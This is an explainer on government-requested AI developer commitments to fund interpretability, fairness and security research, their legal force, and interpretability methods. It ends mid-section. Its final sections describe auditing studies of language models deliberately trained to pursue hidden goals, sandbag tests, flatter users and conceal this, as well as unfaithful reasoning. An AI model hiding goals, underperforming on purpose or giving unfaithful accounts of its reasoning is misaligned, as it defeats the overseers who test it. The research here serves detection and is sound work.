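# The expectation that AI developers fund research on interpretability, fairness, security and robustness against misuse

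## What developers promised, and in what words

Since 2023, governments have asked the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to conduct and fund research on making those systems understandable, fair, secure and hard to misuse. This request originated in two documents. The first is a list of eight commitments that the White House secured from seven companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September. The second is a code of conduct that the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, published in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima Process. Companies adopt both voluntarily, as public promises to a government that themselves carry no penalty if broken.

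The research commitment in each document is a few lines long. It lists topics but doesn't specify an amount of money, a date or an inspector, and most of the difficulty in applying it comes from these omissions.

### The systems and the people who build them

A developer is an organisation that trains an advanced AI system, rather than one that only uses it. The G7 uses "advanced AI systems" to mean the most capable general-purpose models and the products that companies make from them. The seven developers that signed in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also train general-purpose models but did not sign.

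Each product is built around a model, a computer program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The system is the model plus whatever the developer adds to it, such as a chat window, web search and filters that block harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, the system that OpenAI assembles from several models.

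Engineers build a model by setting up layers of simple processing units and feeding them billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, rather than by writing its rules by hand. When the model makes mistakes, a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. These strengths are called weights, and a finished model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of them. A thief who copies the file has the model, which is why developers often mention weights in their promises about security. Training also takes computing power, or "compute", from tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it.

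This way of building models is also why developers cannot fully explain what their products do. A programmer who wrote a tax calculator can point to the line of code that produced a figure. Printing every weight in a model gives no such explanation, because the patterns the model relies on formed during training and nobody labelled them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still "poorly understood". Testing from the outside only partly makes up for this, since results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be once it is in use. A government that wants assurance about such a product cannot simply order the company to apply a standard method, because several of the questions it cares about still need research before such a method exists.

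### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) groups its eight commitments under safety, security and trust. Commitment 1 concerns red-teaming, in which people deliberately search a system for weaknesses, dangerous abilities and ways to misuse it, often by looking for inputs that make it misbehave. Companies promise to use both their own staff and independent experts, and to give significant attention to these dangers: help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias.

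After that list, companies "commit to advancing ongoing research in AI safety" in order "to support these efforts", meaning the red-teaming. Interpretability therefore enters the document as an aid to testing. That makes some sense, since a tester who can see why a model refused a request learns more than one who sees only the refusal. But the word "including" makes the two subjects named, the interpretability of AI systems' decision-making and their robustness against misuse, only examples. A company could advance some other branch of safety research and still argue that it kept its word.

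A few lines earlier, Commitment 1 describes safety and capability evaluations as an open area of scientific inquiry, and companies also promise to advance research in that area.

Commitment 7, under trust, covers bias and privacy. Its title promises to "prioritize research on societal risks", including harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. In the looser paragraph beneath, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research (for the second time), advancing privacy, protecting children and managing risks. Only one of those is plainly research. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to turn all eight commitments into a scoring scheme and found this paragraph the clearest example of vague drafting, asking what would count as satisfactory protection of children.

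Two other commitments mention investment or research, but neither requires research into how AI systems fail. In Commitment 3, companies agree to invest in safeguards for unreleased weights, such as limits on staff access and a programme to detect insider threats, which a company can do with existing methods. Commitment 8 covers research and development of AI for cancer detection, climate change and cyber defence, which has little to do with how the systems themselves fail.

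The eight companies that joined in September 2023 were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, for a total of sixteen. Where the July 2023 commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the September version, changed the comparison to the signing company's own best model. This suited the new signatories, several of which were far behind the industry's most advanced developers and might never have released a model that the July wording covered. The September version also required red-teaming to be consistent with privacy law and contracts, and companies had to consider each listed danger only where it was relevant to the model.

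The wording of the research sentence did not change through all this. The sentence refers to AI systems in general, so neither scope clause clearly limits it. A signatory cannot easily excuse itself by saying its models are small, but it also does not have to do the research on its most capable model, where the answers would matter most.

Accounts of the commitments soon omitted the sentence. The White House's fact sheet for the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), reduced Commitment 1 to security testing before release and left out interpretability. Wang and colleagues have three indicators for red-teaming and none for interpretability or robustness research; their single indicator on safety research comes from Commitment 7.

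### How the promise reached the G7

In the week after the July announcement, the US secretaries of state and commerce, Blinken and Raimondo, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that Washington would work through the Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise these commitments".

The G7 (2023) set out ten possible principles for developers in a ministers' statement of 7 September. The eighth was to prioritise research on "societal, environmental and safety risks". None of the ten mentioned interpretability or misuse. In a leaders' statement of 30 October, the G7 (2023) welcomed two finished G7 documents with the same eleven headings. The longer one, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, ends Action 1 with a full paragraph on research. The shorter one, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles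 for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, has nothing about research under that heading.

That paragraph very probably derives from the White House sentence. Each comes at the end of the first item in its document, after a closely matching list of dangers. The two texts also share whole phrases elsewhere, such as a call for insider-threat programmes "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Inflection AI, a signatory, described the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as building on the promises made in July.

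### Commit, endeavor, prioritize

The G7 text lists more research areas than the White House commitments, but its verb is weaker. American signatories "commit to advancing" research, while organisations under Action 1 "should also endeavor to advance research and investment", which is only a recommendation to try. The word "ongoing" weakens the White House promise too, because a company already doing safety research in July 2023 could keep it by carrying on as before. The G7 wording goes further in including investment, which the American sentence does not mention.

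Action 8 of the code covers research separately and uses stronger verbs. Under its heading, organisations are to "prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks" and prioritise investment in effective mitigation. The heading no longer includes the "environmental" risks of the September draft, though the text below it mentions environmental and climate impacts. Organisations then "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research", so a developer can meet the commitment through its own laboratory, a joint project or a grant. But the examples in Action 8 are democratic values, human rights, children and vulnerable groups, intellectual property, privacy, bias, disinformation and information manipulation. Interpretability, explainability and robustness against misuse appear only in Action 1, behind "should also endeavor", which makes the code weaker on those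 subjects than the American text it grew out of.

"Prioritize" is hard to interpret because it implies a comparison, and neither document specifies what the research should be put ahead of. For example, a hypothetical developer might raise its annual spending on safety research from $10 million to $20 million while its spending on other research grows from $100 million to $1 billion. The increase would surely advance safety research. But few people would say the developer had prioritized it, because its share of total research spending would have fallen from about 9% to about 2%.

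The subjects themselves compare as follows.

| Subject | What the research is for | White House | G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding out what happens inside a model when it produces an output | Commitment 1 | Action 1 |
| Explainability | Giving people a usable and accurate account of why a system produced an output | Absent | Action 1 |
| Robustness against misuse | Making safeguards hold when someone deliberately seeks harmful help | Commitment 1 | Action 1 |
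| Security | Protecting models, weights and surrounding systems from theft, tampering and attack | Safeguards only (Commitment 3) | Actions 1 and 8 |
| Bias and fairness | Detecting and reducing unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people | Commitment 7 | Actions 1 and 8 |
| Disinformation | Limiting false content that people make or spread with AI | Absent | Actions 1 and 8 |
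| Privacy | Keeping personal data from misuse or exposure | Commitment 7 | Action 8 |
| Transparency | Letting outsiders learn how a system works and performs | Reporting only (Commitment 6) | Action 1 |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Building better tests of what a system can do | Commitment 1 | Testing only (Action 1) |
| Safety | A broad label for reducing harm from AI, with disputed limits | Commitments 1 and 7 | Actions 1 and 8 |

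The entries overlap. A company could report a study of how attackers persuade a model to ignore its safeguards as safety, security or robustness research, or as all three. The G7 paragraph also pairs robustness with "trustworthiness", a word broad enough to cover most of the table.

### What neither text contains

Neither document specifies a sum of money, a share of a budget, a number of researchers or a quantity of computing power, and neither sets a deadline for action. Companies intend the American commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The G7 governments called their code a living document and promised to review it, but the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement* page, which covers the Japanese, Italian and Canadian presidencies up to 2025, still carries the research paragraph in its 2023 wording.

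The two texts also don't define the research or distinguish open scientific questions from the routine work of preparing a product for sale. A company could count tuning a filter before a launch as research on robustness against misuse, and neither document gives anyone grounds to object.

The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. In the sentence directly after the research promise, the companies agree to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures. This is the closest the commitments come to a check on research, but a company can describe its procedures fully without disclosing what it studied or spent. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted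 a similar gap in the red-teaming promise, which does not settle how the results should affect a decision to release a model. The G7 governments, by contrast, undertook to develop monitoring tools later, which eventually led to a public questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

There are reasons to leave the commitments open-ended, since discoveries cannot be scheduled and the signatories vary widely. The sixteen American signatories range from Google to companies that mostly do not train models, and the G7 code is also open to universities and charities, so a single figure would have suited almost none of them. Wang and colleagues accept that flexibility is valuable because it lets companies try different approaches. They argue that drafters can keep it and still specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, in an appendix if necessary.

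The drafters made some other commitments easier to check. A developer either has a bounty programme for people who report flaws or does not, and anyone can look for a published report on a new model. For research, the drafters used only the verb "advance", which applies equally to a developer that publishes one interpretability paper a year and one that employs a hundred people on the problem.

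## How binding the commitment is

None of the main laws on advanced AI in the European Union or the United States appears to require developers to fund research on interpretability, fairness, security or misuse. Developers have publicly promised to fund such research, and other laws can apply to some of those promises in narrow circumstances.

Governments and companies use the word "commitment" for things with very different legal force. The weakest is a hope, such as a statement by ministers that companies should study how their models work, when no company has agreed to do so. A public promise is stronger because a named company has said it will do the research, and customers, staff and journalists can hold it to that promise. Sometimes a regulator or court can also act on the promise under a law written for another purpose, such as a law against misleading consumers. The strongest is a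 statutory duty, where a legislature orders the company to do the research and sets a penalty for failing.

### The voluntary texts

The White House commitments of 2023 are public promises, and formally they still stand. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the companies' commitments. A new president could not repeal them because the companies had made them themselves.

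The change of administration probably mattered more because it changed who was asking companies about the commitments. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, told FedScoop that the Trump administration was likely to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their training data and about how they had considered biased or discriminatory effects. The text provides for no inspector, so enforcement depends mostly on the government continuing to ask questions.

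It is unclear whether the commitments have expired, because they last only until regulations cover the same issues. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". California and the EU have since adopted rules on risk assessment, public reporting and the protection of model weights. A company could argue that these rules have replaced the whole list, since the expiry clause treats the commitments as one package. There is also a good argument that the research commitment still applies, because none of the new rules covers research. The document does not specify who decides whether the commitments have expired.

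The G7 code is weaker for a developer that has never endorsed it. The G7 governments wrote it and describe it as "voluntary guidance", so it expresses only their hope for developers that have not agreed to it, even though Action 8 contains the words "organizations commit". It arguably becomes a public promise when a company endorses it or reports on how it applies it. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published such reports through the OECD, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy. Even those organisations have accepted only that they "should also endeavor" to advance interpretability research.

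Later G7 meetings have kept the code voluntary. In March 2024, ministers in Trento planned monitoring tools for organisations that would commit "on a voluntary basis". In June 2025, CAIDP urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, but that December ministers in Montréal still referred to "voluntary actions by AI providers".

Three other lists are also public promises:

- **Canada, September 2023.** The government published a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. It meant the code to apply until a planned AI statute took effect, but the bill died in January 2025. Signatories promise to collaborate with researchers working on responsible AI, which is not the same as paying for the research.
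- **Seoul, May 2024.** Sixteen companies, including Mistral, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in South Korea. They promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk.
- **China, December 2024.** Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. One of these is to advance research on frontier AI safety.

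Wang and colleagues also class the Canadian and Seoul texts as voluntary measures. A company can decline to join, join and do nothing, or do part of the work in a way that outsiders cannot verify. But developers that had promised nothing in Washington joined the Seoul and Chinese lists, so most of the leading developers in the United States, Europe and China have now made some kind of research promise.

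### Robust products and research on robustness

The EU's AI Act, a regulation that binds companies selling into the European market, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust but doesn't require anyone to study robustness. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. They must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output.

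Suppose a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants. It could meet these duties with a simple statistical model that anyone can interpret, standard tests for bias, and a contractor who attacks the system before launch. All of these methods already exist, so the company would not need to discover anything new. If it builds the tool on a large general-purpose model instead, existing methods may not explain the rankings well enough, which gives it a reason to fund research, though it could also go back to the simpler model. A company that spends generously on interpretability research still breaks the law if its product doesn't meet the duties.

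The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply more directly to the companies that made the research commitment. A Code of Practice for these rules, drafted by independent experts, was published in July 2025. The European Commission calls it "a voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal obligations, so the code has more force than the White House or G7 texts.

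The code's chapter on safety and security is the part closest to the research commitment. It covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Its chairs assumed when drafting it that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Measure 8.2 of that chapter is the closest any of these texts comes to a rule about money. Signatories must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. Those resources "will include" staff, money, access to information and computing power. Under the chapter's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum required, so a signatory that paid its risk staff but gave them no computing power would fall short. In the White House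 sentence on research, "including" introduces only examples.

But Measure 8.2 covers resources for risk management, which need not include research. The people assigned responsibility for it include board committees, operational managers and internal auditors. A company could satisfy the measure by running known tests and hiring more compliance staff. The chapter also sets no amount, only that resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks", so the company initially decides how much to provide.

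An appendix on model evaluations is more specific. In the Future of Life Institute copy, it requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate staffing, engineering support and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Where appropriate, teams also get access to a model's activations, the values its internal units take while it processes an input. Many interpretability methods need these values. The developer must then describe the teams' resources in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. None of the voluntary texts requires a developer to give a regulator that information.

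Signatories recognise that the chapter "should encourage" developers to advance the state of the art in safety and security, but this wording is in the recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the chapter's aims, which are not binding. The binding part requires evaluation and risk-modelling methods that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of relevant research, beyond best practice. A signatory must therefore keep up with the best research available, but it can use methods that a rival or a university developed. Supporting scientific study of a model appears once among the measures, as one of eleven examples of how to monitor it after release.

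The stronger pressure to do research comes from Measure 4.2, under which a signatory may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the known safeguards fail under attack, the developer has to restrict the model, hold it back or find a better safeguard. Research then becomes part of the cost of getting a product to market, which could motivate more spending than a general promise would. This pressure is limited because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has most reason to study the problems that block a launch. The chapter lists discriminatory bias and poor explainability as possible sources of systemic risk, and a signatory has to consider them when identifying risks, but it can do that without a research programme.

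### The American state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, does not require developers to fund or conduct research. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased weights.

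The legislators wrote in the act's findings that "industry actors conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts" and that public trust would benefit from access to more information. They responded with disclosure rules and left companies to decide how much research to do. The act sets out to foster only public research, through a plan for a state computing cluster called CalCompute, and that provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

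Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which follows much of the Californian text, also imposes no research duty. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, companies covered by the act must follow a published framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the act, so an audit would cover research spending only if the company had written it into its framework.

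The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* very probably imposes no research duty. Its ten sections cover subjects such as transparency, reporting and violations, and none of their headings concerns research. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, with the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

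The California and Illinois laws also cover fewer subjects than the research commitment. Both define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Research on interpretability and misuse can be relevant to those dangers, but research on whether a chatbot treats groups of people fairly generally isn't.

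### When a company quietly drops a pledge

These state laws can still affect research because they can make a company's own promise enforceable. A developer might, for example, promise to spend a tenth of its research budget on interpretability and advertise its chatbot as safer for that reason, then disband its interpretability team two years later without telling anyone.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. OpenAI has also faced a dispute over a pledge of computing power for safety research.

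In California, how binding a research pledge is depends heavily on where the developer wrote it. If the pledge is in the framework that SB 53 requires, a developer that stopped the research and left the framework unchanged would be failing to comply with it. The developer could lawfully delete the pledge, but if the deletion was a material change, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Breaking either rule carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

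A developer could also avoid the framework rules by putting the pledge in a blog post. SB 53 would still ban materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and this exemption would cover many sincere plans that later changed.

Outside these state AI laws, the obvious tool is consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

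The hypothetical pledge contains a number, so an investigator with access to the accounts could check whether the developer kept it. A promise to "advance" research would be much harder to prove false. Even a precise promise is not deceptive merely because the developer later broke it, since plans change. The FTC would have a better case if the developer never planned to spend the money. It would have its best case if the developer kept advertising the research after disbanding the team, because the advertising would then be a false statement about the present.

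Privacy law offers a partial precedent. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, rented it out anyway, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected both to the broken promise and to the company's applying the new policy to old customers. The precedent is only partial because those customers had handed over their data under the original terms, while a chatbot user gives up nothing so definite in return for a promise about a research budget.

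Materiality is probably the biggest obstacle. Most people choosing a chatbot have never read a research pledge, and a developer could plausibly argue that nobody subscribed because of it. That defence is weaker if the pledge appeared in advertising, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material unless the company shows otherwise. It is also weaker if a customer such as a hospital chose the product partly because of the interpretability work.

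The developer might also argue that a statement about its own research is not advertising. California's Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which concerned Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that the statements were commercial speech and that the state's false-advertising laws could apply to them. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

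The FTC's 2026 inquiries do not yet show how the agency would treat a dropped research pledge. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but declined to give details. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information about potential consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

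The only public information about the subpoenas' contents comes from an unnamed source, who told Axios that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds some of the companies' marketing materials to the list. These are the most relevant here, since a research pledge is most likely to count as deceptive when a company uses it to sell something. None of these accounts mentions research pledges or spending. State officials can also bring cases under their own consumer-protection laws, and Engadget notes that eight attorneys general did so against OpenAI in October over AI safety concerns.

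Even if the FTC won a case against the hypothetical developer, the research would probably not resume. The agency would normally order the developer to stop making the misleading claim, and the developer could comply by deleting the pledge. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind.

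## Research on interpretability and explainability

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model computed, while explainability researchers try to give people a usable and accurate account of why it produced a particular output. The difference affects what a developer can count towards the White House commitment, which mentions only interpretability.

Most of the argument about funding concerns a demanding branch called mechanistic interpretability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as producing explanations of neural networks that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Roughly, an explanation must be about the model itself rather than the product around it, refer to things that exist inside the model, show how one step causes the next, and be open to disproof by experiment. They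 use the term "explanatory faithfulness" for how well an explanation fits a model.

An explanation can meet that definition even if no one outside the field can follow it. A faithful explanation could run to thousands of pages of mathematics and be useless to a nurse or a loan officer. Explainability requires the explanation to be usable by a particular person as well as true.

### Cases near the line

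Suppose a bank's model turns down a mortgage applicant, and the bank says their debts were too high for their income. The applicant can act on that reason by paying off a debt or correcting a wrong figure. To check the reason, the bank can rerun the application with lower debts. If the model still refuses, the reason was false or incomplete, however sensible it sounded. The bank can do this without looking inside the model, so some explainability research needs no interpretability. But for a large model with many interacting inputs, finding the right reason may be much harder than checking one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which blocks the use of opaque models for them.

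Many models write out reasoning steps before they answer. These steps are output from the same model and may leave out something the answer depended on, so they do not necessarily explain it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) found examples of such unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary prompts. Reading the steps is therefore monitoring, and it becomes explainability research when someone tests whether the steps match what drove the answer.

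Developers also train detectors on activations, the internal values of a model as it works. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest kind, a linear probe, with an imaginary model of three units. A researcher averages the model's activations over many texts about cats and gets perhaps 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a "cat" direction, and software can measure how strongly new activations point that way. A developer can do the same for deception or for requests about weapons. This is interpretability research because it measures something inside the model, but it is shallow because the probe does not show how the model uses the pattern. The label can also be wrong. A lie detector that caught only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, according to *A Pragmatic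 Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

Some explanations satisfy people but are wrong. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision, and these parts often look right to a human. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe a test in which researchers set layers of a model to random values, destroying much of what it had learned. The maps barely changed, so they could not have been showing what the trained model had learned. If a developer surveyed users and found that they liked such maps, that would not count as explainability research in the sense used here, because an explanation must also be accurate.

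### Taking a model apart

Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a survey of the field, describes reverse engineering as splitting a model into components, explaining what each one computes and checking their causal effects. A common approach starts by looking for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

Researchers usually cannot read features off single units, because most units respond to several concepts. Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which units 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three units with one concept each could also represent three concepts, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as units are added. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that this packing, called superposition, does the model little harm if the concepts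 are rarely active together.

To undo the packing, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Write the activations at one layer of the model as a list of numbers **x**. The autoencoder turns **x** into a much longer list **f**, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from it. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where **x̂** is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises poor rebuilding and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance between them. Each entry of **f** is then a candidate feature.

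This step uses a lot of computing power. For a layer with 8,000 activations and a list of one million features, the autoencoder needs about 16 billion weights, half to encode the activations and half to rebuild them. Researchers also have to run the original model over a large body of text to collect the activations. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

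Nobody can label 30 million features by hand, so researchers have another AI model name each one from the texts that activate it. These names often oversimplify what a feature responds to. Astral Codex Ten recounts that a feature labelled "God" might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. It also recounts that different teams produced different maps of the same model.

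Next, researchers trace how the features influence each other. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Researchers call a chain like this a circuit. By early 2025 Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

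The last step is to change a feature and check the effect on the model's answer. If the model reaches its answer through "Texas", then suppressing that feature and activating "California" in its place should change the answer to Sacramento. If the model still answers Austin, the account is wrong or leaves out another route to the answer. Anthropic publicly demonstrated the general technique with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Changing many other features steers behaviour less effectively. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer behaviour.

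Interpretability research needs people who can train large networks, engineers who can record and alter activations in a running model, and researchers who can design tests that could disprove their own hypotheses. It can also be very slow. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding the units involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those units explained less of the model's performance. Academics can do a good deal on small models with modest computing power, as Amodei says, but nobody can study the internals of a closed commercial model without its developer's cooperation.

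In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that much of the first step may be unnecessary. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions in which a unit can respond) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this view, the units that seemed to mix unrelated concepts mostly had a common theme that researchers had missed. A well-known "cat and car" unit in an image model, for example, turned out to detect V-shapes. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work a solid contribution but warned that the 90% figure is not comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%, and that some of the excitement was excessive. Even if researchers knew each unit's main function, they would still have to do most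 of the tracing.

### Searching for planted flaws

It is hard to tell whether interpretability methods find real problems, because nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone else to find it without telling them what it is.

In the best-known test of this kind, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to four teams, who knew neither the goal nor how the model had been trained. Three teams found the goal, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The result is encouraging for research on model internals, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

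A later game produced less encouraging results for the same tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team had to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Sparse autoencoders and probes showed promise only after the game, when the researchers already knew which ones were. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have worked without that knowledge.

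Blinding an auditor takes some care, especially when the auditor is an AI agent that might look for the answer in the software. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could examine medical models only by sending them inputs. The researchers confirmed beforehand that all 32 flawed models gave output in the same form as their clean versions. They also saved a record of every call and read those in which the auditor's code tried to look inside the tool.

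Ten models and four teams are too few for reliable statistics, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it could make ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

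The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had another AI model write many text fragments for the target to continue, on the theory that continuing text may expose information the target conceals in conversation. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that read or changed a model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

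Sheshadri and colleagues found that part of the problem was the investigator, which sometimes underused a tool or could not separate useful evidence from noise. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger investigator or an experienced human might get more from the same tools. The results are still a reason not to assume that research on internals will work better than careful questioning, at least for behaviours that the right questions can reveal.

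### Predicting what a model will do

Flaws that researchers deliberately train into a model may be unusually easy to detect in its internals, because the training that creates them is narrow and artificial. Karvonen and colleagues therefore studied odd behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained in.

In one case, Google's Gemma model was given a short function called `randomNum` and answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. The researchers suspected that the input names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. This explanation is good for a user because it is short and predicts what the model will do next, but it doesn't describe what happened inside Gemma.

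The researchers used thousands of investigations like this one to test whether interpretability tools help an AI predict behaviour. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed the rate by 15 or less. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders.

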